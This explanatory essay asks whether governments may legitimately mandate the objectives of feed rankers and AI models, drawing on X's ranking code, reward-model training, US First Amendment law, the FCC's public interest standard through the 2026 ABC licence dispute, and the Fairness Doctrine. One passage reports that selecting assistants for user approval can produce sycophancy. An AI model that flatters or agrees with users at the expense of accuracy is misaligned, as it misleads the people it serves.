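# Can regulators legitimately mandate what AI products optimize for?

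## What it means to tell a product what to optimize for

The makers of social media feeds and AI assistants choose what these products optimize for. A feed comes from a recommender system, software that chooses and orders the items a user sees. An assistant is a conversational AI product that answers, advises or acts for a user; a companion chatbot is an assistant built for an ongoing personal relationship. Engineers train or tune each of these systems to maximize a quantity, called its objective. For feeds, the objective has mostly been engagement, meaning observable activity such as likes, comments, watch time and return visits. For assistants, it is often some form of user approval.

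Governments now want a say in that choice. California has passed laws on personalized feeds for minors (feeds ordered by data about the individual user), and the European Union and China have their own feed rules. Meta settled with a group of US states in 2026, and the US federal government has demanded politically neutral AI. The United States also has a much older precedent in broadcasting, where stations have held their licences since 1927 on condition that they serve the public interest. Whether a government may intervene in what a product optimizes for is a question of law and political principle, and partly of engineering, because an official who wants to change a product's goal has to know where that goal is set.

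### How a feed ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, has published large parts of its ranking code, so its feed is the easiest to describe. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes the 2025 version. When a user opens the For You feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Machine-learning models estimate how the user would react to each one. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last step mixes in advertisements.

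The order comes from a ranking score, a weighted sum of predicted reactions:

score = w₁ × p(reaction 1) + w₂ × p(reaction 2) + …

Here p(like) is the estimated probability that this user will like this post, and its weight w is how much the platform counts a like. In the notes to its May 2026 code, X (2026) lists fifteen such reactions, from replying and reposting to lingering on a post. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. Most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), although a full formula often has hundreds of other terms and adjustments.

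*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the formula's probabilities, which are forecasts that can turn out right or wrong, from its weights, which are the platform's judgments of what each reaction is worth. In 2023, X gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. The reply weight it published in August 2026 was 5.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that judgment. Suppose a feed has two candidate items to show, and p(worthwhile) is the estimated chance that the user would say in a survey that an item was worth their time. The platform gives likes a weight of 1 and comments a weight of 15.

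| Invented example | p(like) | p(comment) | p(worthwhile) | Score from likes and comments | Score with a weight of 2 on "worthwhile" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Item B | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 1.43 |

On likes and comments alone, A ranks well above B. When the platform adds the survey term, B ranks first, as it would with any survey weight above 1.55. No positive weights on likes and comments alone can put B first, because A leads on both. If a regulator ordered the platform to stop counting comments, A would still lead by 0.10 to 0.08. Changing the order requires adding a new signal or changing the form of the formula.

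Li and Gao found something similar on a larger scale. They rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and ran it on posts about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure advantage of low-credibility sources, and sometimes increased it. Holding down a post's score until its predicted replies and quotes passed a threshold did reduce that advantage. The study was a simulation and judged credibility by the sites a post linked to, so its result is little more than a reason to look beyond the weights.

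At Instagram, another optimizer also does much of the work of setting the weights. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers, describes software that tunes the weights in live experiments against a few company-wide metrics. For five of the six ranking terms studied, the main metric was sessions, roughly the number of separate visits, which serves as a proxy for daily active users. So the objective exists at two levels, in the weights and in the metrics used to tune them. If a law fixed the weight on comments, the software would still tune the other weights to increase visits.

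According to the same paper, adding a term to the formula is a configuration change that ships in hours, so a company can't plausibly claim that compliance is technically infeasible. But the change can be reversed just as quickly, and its effect may not last. One term that raised sessions by 0.066% at launch showed no detectable gain after eight weeks in which Meta retuned the rest of the formula, though nobody at Meta was trying to cancel it. A term that a court or agency imposed could lose its effect in the same way, without anyone acting in bad faith.

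Published weights also become outdated quickly. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code, tracks the penalty for a predicted "not interested" click, which went from 43.2 points in August 2026 to 55.72 in December, through three intermediate values. A statute that specified the penalty would have been out of date within weeks.

A regulator would also have to check what the product optimizes for. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where X's 2025 code depended on models, services, lists or settings that the company had not released. For instance, the discount on posts from strangers had a default of 0.75 in the code, but the live system could override it. X's August 2026 release did include the weights, as TechCrunch reported in an article reposted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, but outsiders still cannot confirm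 that the published code is what X runs. A regulator with the power to demand internal records and inspect the live system could verify much more.

### How an assistant acquires its goals

An assistant has no comparable list of weights that an official could read. Its developers start by training a large language model to predict text, which gives it broad abilities but no particular manner of answering. They then show human raters two answers to the same question and record which one each rater prefers. From many such choices they train a reward model, a second system that gives any answer a score r. The usual method fits the scores so that

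p(rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. The developers then adjust the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. For mathematics and code, they can often replace the rater with an automatic check that the answer works.

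Written specifications are another source of goals. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude. Both are long documents on how the assistant should behave, and they shape the product when raters or another AI model grade answers against them.

Product metrics are the last influence on what an assistant is optimized for, and they are easy to overlook. A company tries two versions of an assistant on live users and keeps the one with more thumbs-up ratings or better retention (the share of users who come back). In this way, the company can select for return visits without telling the model to seek them. People also tend to like an assistant that agrees with them, so selecting for high ratings can lead to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

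So a company couldn't follow an order to "put a weight of 2 on honesty", because there is no such weight to set. A regulator could make rules about the instructions to raters, the specification, or the metrics used to decide which version to release, or it could instead test the finished product's answers. None of these is enough alone. For example, a company can publish a specification that puts honesty first and still release whichever version its users rate highest.

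### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Nobody can directly observe whether a post was worth reading or whether an answer did someone good. An optimizer needs a number, so every goal, whether public-spirited or commercial, needs a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the goal's author cares about. The "worthwhile" column in the example relies on a survey of a few users, whose answers may not reflect what was good for them, and on a model that predicts how everyone else would have answered.

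Engagement is a weaker proxy for what users value than it seems. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance that a viewer will like a post and that viewer's past rate of liking posts in general, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer rather than the post. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with that of their engagement feeds. That study also relied on a proxy, since a language model labelled the posts. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) proposes a more careful way to set weights, in which a reaction counts for more when it closely tracks value to the user and for less when the prediction of it is noisy. This improves the proxy but does not measure value directly.

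Optimizing for an imperfect measure tends to make it less reliable. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to the claim that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Part of the reason is selection. If a proxy equals the true goal plus some error, choosing the items with the highest proxy scores favors large errors as well as real merit, and harder selection can increase the share of error. The other reason is that creators learn what the score rewards and supply it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* raised this risk when Twitter first published its formula.

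X's treatment of replies looks like an example of this. Li and Gao class replies as thoughtful reactions, since writing one takes effort, and X long gave them a high weight. But people can also write posts designed to attract replies. According to Mick, X added labels in November 2026 for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and X describes the reply label as stopping predicted replies from counting towards such a post's ranking. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the change was live. If a legislature had written "replies" into a statute, it would have to pass an amendment to make the kind of change X can make in a week.

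### Four kinds of rule

A goal mandate names a goal the product must serve. In the invented feed, that would be an order to give weight to "worthwhile". This is the most direct way to move item B up, and it leaves the government, or someone it appoints, to decide what "worthwhile" means.

A goal ban forbids a product from pursuing a named goal, or from pursuing it by named means. For example, it could forbid ranking children's feeds to maximize time spent, or using a child's browsing history to do so. Officials only have to identify one bad goal or method, rather than define a good feed. The example showed the weakness of this approach, since A still beats B without comments.

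A process duty requires a company to assess and reduce risks but lets the company choose the goal. The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes such duties on very large platforms. These duties avoid fixing a proxy in law, but they make it hard to say when a company has done enough.

A choice duty requires a company to offer users an alternative, such as a feed without profiling. The company keeps its own formula, and users decide whether to accept it. R Street's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* criticizes a 2021 Senate bill that would have required a feed that used no user data except what users had supplied for that purpose. The paper, from a think tank that opposes most of these laws, argues that a hiking app unable to recommend nearby trails would be less useful and no safer. That is a fair criticism of a broad bill, but less so of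 a rule confined to the largest social networks.

Laws often combine several of these, and one kind of rule can become another. If an official keeps rejecting a company's risk assessment until the company changes its ranking, the official has turned a process duty into something close to a mandate.

### The speech law that applies in the United States

The First Amendment limits what governments may do about speech, and it protects editorial judgment, a speaker's choice of what to include, exclude and emphasize. The test a court applies depends on the kind of law. A content-based law applies to speech because of its topic or message, and it usually faces strict scrutiny, which most laws fail: the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A content-neutral law applies regardless of the message and faces intermediate scrutiny, which many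 laws survive. The government must then show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. If a court finds that a law regulates only conduct, with no expression at stake, neither test applies and the government nearly always wins.

The rule against compelled speech means that a government generally may not force people to express or carry a message. Courts are more lenient when the government requires businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell. An order to promote civic news would be very hard to defend in court, because it is content-based (it favors a subject) and compels companies to carry speech. A ban on using a child's browsing history to rank posts has a better chance of surviving, because it applies whatever the posts are about. Companies argue that even a rule like this regulates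 speech, because ordering posts is editorial judgment.

The Supreme Court came close to that question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that platforms applying their own content standards to a feed "are making expressive choices". The opinion expressly left open the case of a feed that responds only to how users behave, with no content standards of the company's own. A feed ranked by p(like) and p(comment), the predicted chances that a user will like or comment on a post, might be one. R Street takes the ruling to mean that algorithmic decisions are ultimately editorial decisions, which goes further than the opinion did.

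*Moody* also affects how companies challenge speech laws. A company can bring a facial challenge, which attacks a law across all its uses, or an as-applied challenge, which attacks its use against one party. The Court set aside both lower-court judgments because neither court had examined everything the laws covered. To get a speech law struck down on its face, a company must generally show that the unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh the constitutional ones, which is hard when the law covers many different products.

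Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. Courts disagree about whether that protection applies when a platform's algorithm recommends a harmful post.

### What "legitimate" means

A rule's legitimacy is separate from its legality and its effectiveness, because a rule can survive in court and still be a bad use of power, or be fair and achieve nothing. To act legitimately, the body that sets the rule needs lawful authority, granted by a legislature and allowed by the constitution. It must also be able to give those bound by the rule, including the author whose post drops down the feed, a reason they could recognize as one even if they disagree with it. Users' reports that they regret the time they spent might qualify, but a minister's dislike of the posts does not. The procedure must be fair, with notice,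 a chance to respond, written reasons and an appeal to someone independent. Fair procedure is a concern in settlements, where a company may agree to terms that no court has tested because fighting on would cost more.

The last part is limits on abuse, and the invented feed shows why they are necessary. If the third column were renamed p(patriotic), a weight of 2 would still lift item B over item A for every user within hours, and nobody scrolling past would notice. Whoever has the power to add a column can use it for good or bad reasons, and so can their successor.

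## Broadcast licences and the public interest standard, 1927 to 2026

Since 1927, American law has mandated a goal for broadcasters, which is to serve the public interest. Congress has never defined that term, so the officials who grant licences have had to decide what it means.

Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927 because stations on the same frequencies were interfering with one another. The Act created the Federal Radio Commission, which could grant or renew a licence only if doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Communications Act of 1934 gave that power to a new Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and kept the test. A station gets exclusive use of a frequency in its area without paying for it, and in return it must serve the public. The FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed in response to a lawsuit by the ABC television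 network, still describes the bargain that way. The usual justification for the bargain, known as the scarcity rationale, is that there are fewer frequencies than people who want them.

A television licence now ordinarily lasts eight years. The FCC must renew it if the station has served the public interest, has committed no serious violations and has shown no pattern of smaller ones. If the commission can't make those findings, it must hold a hearing.

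The same laws deny the commission any power to censor broadcasts or interfere with free speech by radio (section 29 of the Radio Act, now section 326 of the Communications Act). But most of what a station does is speech. In *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest*, Samples and Matzko (2020) ask how a commission could judge one station's speech better for the public than another's without censoring anyone.

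### How officials filled in the standard

The commission had an easy early case in KFKB, a Kansas station whose owner, John Brinkley, used it to sell patent medicines and an operation that implanted goat glands in men as a cure for infertility. The commission refused to renew the licence, and nobody disputed that the programs were the reason. In 1931 the federal appeals court in Washington held that this was not censorship, because the commission had judged past conduct and had not blocked any broadcast in advance. Four months later, in *Near v. Minnesota*, the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not silence a newspaper even for what it had already printed. So radio had much weaker protection than print. Brinkley soon returned to the air through a powerful new station just across the Mexican border, which broadcast into the United States.

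A political critic soon lost his station under the same reasoning. Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister in Los Angeles, broadcast on KGEF, which had about 600,000 regular listeners. His attacks over a stock fraud drove the district attorney and the city prosecutor from office, and a court later convicted the district attorney of taking a bribe. When KGEF's licence came up for renewal in 1930, the former city prosecutor, Lloyd Nix, presented the case against Shuler at the commission's hearing, which the commission's own examiner would normally have done. Shuler had to prove that the broadcasts served the public interest, whereas the burden of proof had been on the accuser in a defamation suit that the former mayor had already brought and lost.

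The examiner thought Shuler had spread unverified rumors but recommended renewal, because other groups filled 20 of the station's 23 weekly hours. The full commission refused to renew the licence, and the appeals court upheld the refusal in *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Commission* (1932). According to Samples and Matzko, the commission's reasons included offending religious listeners, inspiring "political distrust and civic discord" and using the word "pimp" on air.

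Samples and Matzko, then at the libertarian Cato Institute, picked their cases to argue against applying the standard to social media, so KFKB and KGEF are weak evidence about ordinary renewals. But the commission showed its preferences when it chose between applicants, too. In 1933 it took a frequency from two Chicago stations and gave it to one in Gary, Indiana, partly because the Gary station's programs for immigrants taught loyalty and citizenship. It labelled the stations of the Chicago Federation of Labor and the Socialist Party "propaganda" outlets. Both kept broadcasting, but only after supporters campaigned for them nationally.

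The Supreme Court approved a broad reading of the standard in *NBC v. United States* (1943). The FCC had adopted rules to loosen the networks' hold over local stations. NBC argued that the public interest standard was too vague to support the rules, and that they violated the First Amendment. Justice Felix Frankfurter rejected both arguments. Besides policing traffic on the airwaves, Frankfurter wrote, the commission had to determine "the composition of that traffic", and refusing a licence on valid public interest grounds did not deny free speech. But these rules concerned contracts rather than programs, and Frankfurter added that the case would be wholly different if the commission chose among applicants by their political, economic or social views. (The rules also pushed NBC to sell one of its two networks, which became ABC.)

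In 1946 the FCC tried to write down what it expected of stations. *Public Service Responsibility of Broadcast Licensees*, known as the Blue Book, compared the programs stations had promised with the ones they aired. The commission would look for programs without sponsors, local live programs, discussion of public issues, and restraint in advertising. Broadcasters denounced the report as censorship, and the commission never took away a licence for falling short of it. In a 1960 policy statement, the commission listed fourteen kinds of programming that stations usually needed to offer, from children's shows to farm reports, and told each station to find out what its community needed.

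Under thresholds the commission adopted in the 1970s, its staff could renew a television licence without sending it to the commissioners if the station's programming was at least 10% non-entertainment, 5% local and 5% news or public affairs. Anyone with a program log could check this, but airtime is a poor measure of how well a station serves the public. A station could meet the thresholds with discussion shows early on Sunday morning, when few people were watching.

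The FCC dropped such guidelines for radio in 1981 and for television in 1984, along with its limits on advertising time and its required surveys of community needs. For their general programming, stations now had to file little more than a quarterly list of local issues and the programs that had covered them. Mark Fowler, who became chairman in 1981, argued that the public's interest defined the public interest, so a program served people if they watched it. This replaced airtime with another proxy, audience size. Platforms use similar reasoning when they treat engagement as proof that users are well served.

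Congress left the public interest standard in the statute, so later commissions inherited full power over licences but almost none of the definitions of that standard. The FCC's 2026 brief quotes a 1983 court decision for the principle that a licence is a "public trust", but the judges in that case upheld most of the radio deregulation.

### Few stations lose their licences

By historians' counts, roughly 140 stations lost a licence between 1934 and the late 1970s, a period when thousands of stations had to apply for renewal every three years. Most lost it for lying to the commission, technical violations or business misconduct rather than for their programs.

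WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi, is the best-known exception. Nearly half the people in its area were Black, but the station largely ignored them, promoted segregation and cut off network coverage of the civil rights movement. In 1964 Everett Parker of the United Church of Christ had volunteers record a week of WLBT's broadcasts, and the church asked the FCC not to renew the station's licence. The commission replied that viewers had no right to take part in the case, and it gave the station another year. The appeals court ruled in 1966 that viewers did have that right. The FCC then renewed the licence again, and the court threw out that renewal in 1969. A nonprofit group took over the station in 1971 and soon appointed a Black general manager.

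The church won because it could point to specific broadcasts and to viewers the station had shut out, and some conduct clearly violates even a vague duty. But the FCC resisted the challenge at every stage, so the WLBT case supports letting the public bring evidence to a court more than it supports trusting an agency with a broad standard.

The commission more often influenced programming without acting against a licence, a practice lawyers call "regulation by raised eyebrow". In 1971 it issued a notice reminding radio stations that they were responsible for knowing whether song lyrics promoted drug use, and some stations dropped songs to be safe. A few years later, chairman Richard Wiley pressed the television networks to keep sex and violence out of the early evening, and they adopted a "family viewing hour". A federal judge ruled in 1976 that Wiley's pressure had violated the First Amendment.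 An appeals court set the ruling aside in 1979 because the dispute should have gone to the FCC first.

Officials have good reason to prefer a warning to an order. They can issue a warning without evidence or a vote, and a broadcaster that gives in has no order to appeal.

### The revival under Brendan Carr

President Donald Trump made Brendan Carr chairman of the FCC in January 2025. Carr immediately took up the commission's news distortion policy, which dates from the late 1960s and forbids stations to deliberately falsify the news. The commission had traditionally required outside evidence of intent, such as a witness or an internal memo, to avoid judging whether reports were true.

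On 16 January 2025, days before Carr took over, FCC staff rejected four complaints. The Center for American Rights, a conservative legal group, had filed three, against ABC, CBS and NBC stations, over their coverage of the 2024 election. The Media and Democracy Project had filed the fourth, opposing the renewal of a Fox station's licence mainly because of defamation claims against Fox News. On 22 January, under Carr, the commission reopened the Center's three complaints and left the Fox dismissal in place, according to ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the network's lawsuit.

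Neither the law nor the broadcasts had changed in those six days, though the four cases weren't identical and the commission said it revived the ABC complaint because staff had dismissed it after too little investigation. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, had predicted that the complaint would stay open because "the process is the punishment", and it was still pending in August 2026.

In September 2025 Jimmy Kimmel, the host of a late-night show on ABC, criticized how Trump and his supporters had reacted to the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said on a podcast that companies could "do this the easy way or the hard way" and that the FCC would have more work to do if they didn't take action on Kimmel. ABC suspended the show within hours and brought it back five days later.

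The commission must also approve transfers of licences, which gives it leverage over any broadcaster that wants to merge. In July 2025 it approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, the parent of CBS, after Skydance promised an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at the network.

### Equal time and The View

The equal time rule is far more precise than the public interest standard. Under section 315 of the Communications Act, a station that gives airtime to one candidate for an office must offer equal opportunities to rivals who ask. The rule exempts genuine news interviews, and in 2002 FCC staff ruled that *The View*, ABC's daytime talk show, qualified.

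In January 2026 the FCC issued guidance warning stations not to assume that talk shows were exempt from the equal time rule. According to ABC, Carr saw no reason to apply the same scrutiny to talk radio, where conservative hosts dominate, and said that "fake news" television would not qualify for the exemption. *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026) examines this contrast between late-night television and talk radio. The rule about airtime is clear, but its exemption depends on what counts as news, and officials have as much freedom in deciding that as they have under the broader public interest standard.

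James Talarico, a candidate for the Senate in Texas, appeared on *The View* on 2 February 2026. Nine days later FCC staff wrote to ABC's Houston station about possible violations, and in March they ordered it to petition for a new ruling on whether the show was exempt. ABC says the commission had never before forced a station to file such a petition. In July the staff asked for two years of the show's internal messages about candidates and a dated list of political donations by individual employees and co-hosts. A second letter that month extended the questions to *Good Morning America* and the evening news.

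ABC argued that the 2002 ruling had settled the matter. *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'* (Noveck, 2026) reported that the public had submitted more than 77,000 comments by early July. ABC said that most supported the show. No ruling on the petition was publicly known by early December 2026.

The rule was meant to give rival candidates equal access, but the FCC's inquiry reduced candidate appearances on *The View* long before any ruling. Tani (2026), in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*, reported in July that the program had booked fewer candidates since February. According to ABC's August complaint, no candidate had appeared since the inquiry began, and producers had also held back video clips that might count as an appearance.

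### The early review of ABC's licences

The FCC licenses stations, not networks, but ABC owns eight, in New York, Los Angeles, Chicago, Philadelphia, Houston, San Francisco, Fresno and Durham, North Carolina. On 28 April 2026 the commission's Media Bureau ordered all eight to apply for renewal within 30 days. Their licences were due to expire between December 2028 and August 2031. Before that week the FCC had not demanded an early renewal in more than half a century. No renewal application from any of the eight stations had ever failed.

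The day before the order, Trump had demanded that ABC fire Kimmel over a joke about the First Lady. The commission instead cited its investigation, begun in March 2025, into whether diversity programs at Disney, ABC's parent company, amounted to unlawful discrimination. Its rules allow it to require an early renewal application when it considers one essential to an investigation. TV Technology's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* quotes the commission's complaint that Disney had only "purported to respond" to two letters of inquiry. The order's second stated purpose was to ensure that ABC was meeting its public interest obligations "more broadly". After the review began, conservative groups petitioned the FCC to refuse renewal, arguing that the network was biased, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

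In a public notice on 28 May, the FCC wrote that broadcasters hold spectrum for free while others pay billions for it, and cited a television spectrum auction that had raised $19.8 billion. In return, it said, broadcasters act as trustees for their local communities, and a station that fails in that duty can lose its licence to someone who will fulfil it. The notice, as quoted in TV Technology's *FCC Reminds Broadcasters of Their Public Interest Obligations*, also repeats Frankfurter's point that refusing a licence in the public interest is not a denial of free speech. That fairly summarises one side of *NBC v. United States*, but it should be read alongside Frankfurter's warning about choosing licensees by their political views. Gomez replied that the public interest "does not mean this administration's interests".

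ABC and Disney sued for retaliation in August, a claim that a court can decide without defining the public interest. ABC had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's action would deter an ordinary broadcaster from speaking, and that the speech was the reason for the action. On the last point, ABC relied on timing and on Carr's statements, including a March 2026 warning that stations airing "fake news" would lose their licences if they did not correct course. Carr also said that, as part of the licence review, the FCC would consider ABC's decision not to carry a July presidential address live. According to ABC, the commission could prolong the review or rule against the stations but could not approve them, because the law bars it from granting a renewal more than 30 days before a licence expires.

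The FCC replied that it had issued the order because Disney had not cooperated, not because of Kimmel's joke. The investigation has a legal basis, since courts have long held that intentional employment discrimination can be grounds for denying a renewal. The commission also argued that the review did ABC little harm, because a station keeps broadcasting while its application is pending and during any appeal. It promised to grant the renewals if the evidence supported them, and argued that only an appeals court could hear the case.

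The dates are consistent with both explanations. The order came one day after Trump's demand and a week after Disney sent its second set of answers, on 21 April, which the FCC found inadequate. But the staff did not send Disney their eleven-page explanation of what was wrong with those answers until 15 May, more than two weeks after the order. An agency mainly interested in getting the missing documents would normally ask for them before putting eight licences in question. The discrimination inquiry also doesn't explain why the FCC would weigh the network's choice not to air a speech.

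Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington sided with ABC on 25 November 2026, writing, "This is not a close case". AliKhan halted the early review while the lawsuit continues and refused to dismiss the suit (Lindsay, *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*, 2026). According to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026), AliKhan reasoned that the possible loss of a licence was severe enough to make a broadcaster of ordinary firmness hold back. The commission could still enforce the law as it saw fit if it did not punish speech it disliked.

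The public interest standard therefore remains as *NBC v. United States* left it, valid in general but open to challenge when officials misuse it. ABC had also asked for a ban on any other formal or informal threats meant to change its programming. Kunzelman and Bedayn explain in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* that the judge refused because the network had not specified what those threats might be. So the injunction stops one proceeding but does not cover new threats, such as those an official might make in a podcast interview. The FCC called the ruling wrong and said it expected to win the case in full. No appeal had been publicly reported by early December.

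### Threats, and a standard with a definition

From the first podcast warning to the injunction, the FCC did not revoke or refuse any ABC licence, but the pressure still changed what ABC broadcast. ABC suspended Kimmel, and candidates were missing from *The View*. ABC says it would not ordinarily have livestreamed the July address, but did so after weighing the risk of retaliation. It had also answered more than 600 requests from the commission and handed over more than 13,000 pages of documents.

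ABC has an obvious interest in describing itself as intimidated, and the FCC calls any effects on ABC's speech minimal and self-inflicted. The network did resist by putting Kimmel back on the air and keeping the address off its main channel. But a company of Disney's size can afford years of litigation. ABC's complaint cites an Associated Press report on KCBS, a California radio station that demoted an anchor and cut back political programming after the FCC investigated its reports about immigration agents. Other stations may have made similar choices without anyone reporting them.

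It's much harder to show that the standard improves programming. ABC's eight stations produce over 390 hours of local news a week, about 49 hours each, and the network cites this as proof of public service. But seven of the eight also lead their markets in local news viewing, so the stations might air that much news for the ratings alone, and no one can say how much of it they air because of the licence duty.

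Gomez took the injunction as proof that the FCC is a "paper tiger" whose threats fail when companies fight them, according to Commander (2026), in *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*. Days earlier, after the commission's November meeting, Gomez had called for a defined public interest standard, according to Coats (2026), in *Carr Defends Severs as Gomez Seeks Hard Limits on FCC*. Mark Fowler, the former chairman who had trusted audiences to define the public interest, gave a declaration supporting ABC's request for an injunction, according to the docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*.

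Defining the public interest in specific terms, such as a required amount of local news, would let stations and judges tell whether a station has complied. But stations could meet such a requirement with programs hardly anyone watched, as they could under the 1970s guidelines. A required quantity of news is also a content-based rule of the kind that courts distrust outside broadcasting.

A definition of the public interest would also leave the FCC with most of the tools it used against ABC, namely its letters of inquiry, its say over mergers and its rule on early renewals. A staff bureau issued the April order, which rested mainly on the early renewal rule.

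## The Fairness Doctrine

From 1949 to 1987, the FCC's Fairness Doctrine defined one part of the public interest standard by requiring stations to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views on them. This was a fairly mild goal mandate because the FCC specified the outcome, an audience that had heard more than one side, but let stations choose the programs and speakers.

### Two duties and a right of reply

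In the early 1940s the commission told stations not to advocate causes of their own. The 1949 report that created the doctrine also lifted this ban on editorials, provided that stations aired other people's views as well.

Broadcasters' first duty was to devote a reasonable share of airtime to controversial issues of public importance. The FCC almost never enforced it. The best-known exception came in 1976, when the commission found that a West Virginia radio station had failed to cover strip mining, a major local issue.

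Most disputes concerned the second duty, to give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. This duty applied to a station's programming as a whole, so a one-sided documentary was acceptable if other programs presented the other side. From 1963, a station that sold time to one side had to give the other side free time if nobody would pay for the reply.

In 1967 the FCC added two narrower rules, which the Supreme Court quoted in full in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). The personal attack rule covered attacks on the honesty, character or integrity of an identified person or group during a discussion of a controversial issue. Within a week, the station had to notify the target, send a tape, script or summary of the attack, and offer time to respond. The political editorial rule gave a station that endorsed a candidate 24 hours to notify the rivals and offer them a reply.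 Both rules were much easier to check than the general duty because an official only had to establish whether a broadcast contained an attack or endorsement and whether the station made its offer on time.

### How a complaint worked

The FCC did not monitor stations for fairness, so enforcement depended on complaints from the public. A viewer had to complain to the station first. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the viewer could write to the FCC with evidence strong enough to show a violation unless the station rebutted it. The D.C. Circuit's *American Security Council Education Foundation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1979), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, lists what the commission required:

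- the station, and the date and time of the program
- the particular controversial issue
- the basis for claiming that the station had presented only one side
- whether the station had given, or planned to give, an opportunity for other views

Most people failed on the third item. A viewer had to follow the station's news and public affairs programs long enough to say what they had left out, and the station had no duty to hand over tapes or records. *Broadcast Fairness* (Rowan, 1984) describes the five-page form the FCC sent to many complainants, most of whom never wrote back. The official in charge of enforcement told Rowan, a former NBC News correspondent, "Of course we make it tough." The commission's reason was that stations would avoid controversy if they had to defend themselves against every vague accusation.

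When a complaint passed this test, the FCC asked the station to respond, then considered whether the station had acted reasonably and in good faith. This standard gave stations wide discretion to decide what the issue was, whether it was controversial and who should speak. If the station lost, the FCC usually sent a letter of admonishment or asked it to explain how it would provide balance. The FCC never fined a station under the general doctrine, and no station lost its licence for unfairness alone. WXUR, a conservative religious station in Pennsylvania, came closest. The FCC refused to renew its licence in 1970, partly for fairness violations, but the appeals court upheld the refusal because the owners had misrepresented their plans.

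A complaint could get results quickly. In the spring of 1980, KKHI in San Francisco aired 135 paid spots for a ballot proposition on rent control and apparently nothing against it. Opponents complained, and the FCC gave the station four days to answer. The FCC found the first answer too vague about how much time the opponents would get. KKHI then gave them 42 free spots, which brought the ratio between the two sides for the last month of the campaign to about 1.4 to 1.

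Abate, a motorcyclists' organization, fared worse when it complained that a ten-minute CBS segment broadcast in September 1979 had treated opponents of compulsory helmets unfairly. The FCC took until September 1980 to ask CBS for a response, and it dismissed the complaint in April 1981. It counted 30 seconds in favor of helmets and 15 against, and concluded that CBS had not been unreasonable. It declined to judge how each side came across, because that would have meant reviewing the editing. The FCC used airtime as a proxy for fairness, which was a poor measure here because Abate's complaint was about ridicule.

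The American Security Council Education Foundation, a group concerned with national defense, transcribed a year of CBS Evening News reports on defense and foreign affairs and sorted every sentence by how it portrayed the threat to the United States. It found that 3.5% of the sentences implied the threat was greater than the government thought, 34.6% about the same and 61.8% smaller. The FCC rejected the group's complaint, and the D.C. Circuit agreed by six votes to three that "national security" was not a well-defined issue. The majority reasoned that a remark about amnesty for draft evaders doesn't balance or contradict a remark about an arms treaty. That was a sound objection to the method, but it also meant that the doctrine couldn't be used against a general slant across many issues.

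Few complainants won. The first row below comes from the D.C. Circuit and the others from Rowan.

| Period | Complaints | Stations asked to respond | Rulings against stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 1973 | about 2,400 | 94 | not given |
| Fiscal 1973–1976 | 49,801 | about 4 per 1,000 | about 1 per 1,000 |
| Fiscal 1980 | 10,301 | 28 | 6 |
| 1981 | 5,932 | not given | 3 |

The figures in the first two rows can't measure the same thing. Rowan found that 80 to 90% of "complaints" were telephone calls, which may explain the gap. Even if only 1,000 to 2,000 of the 1980 complaints were letters, the six adverse rulings would mean that less than 1% succeeded. All three stations that lost in 1981 had failed to identify a sponsor properly, and none lost for imbalance alone.

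### Red Lion and the rights of listeners

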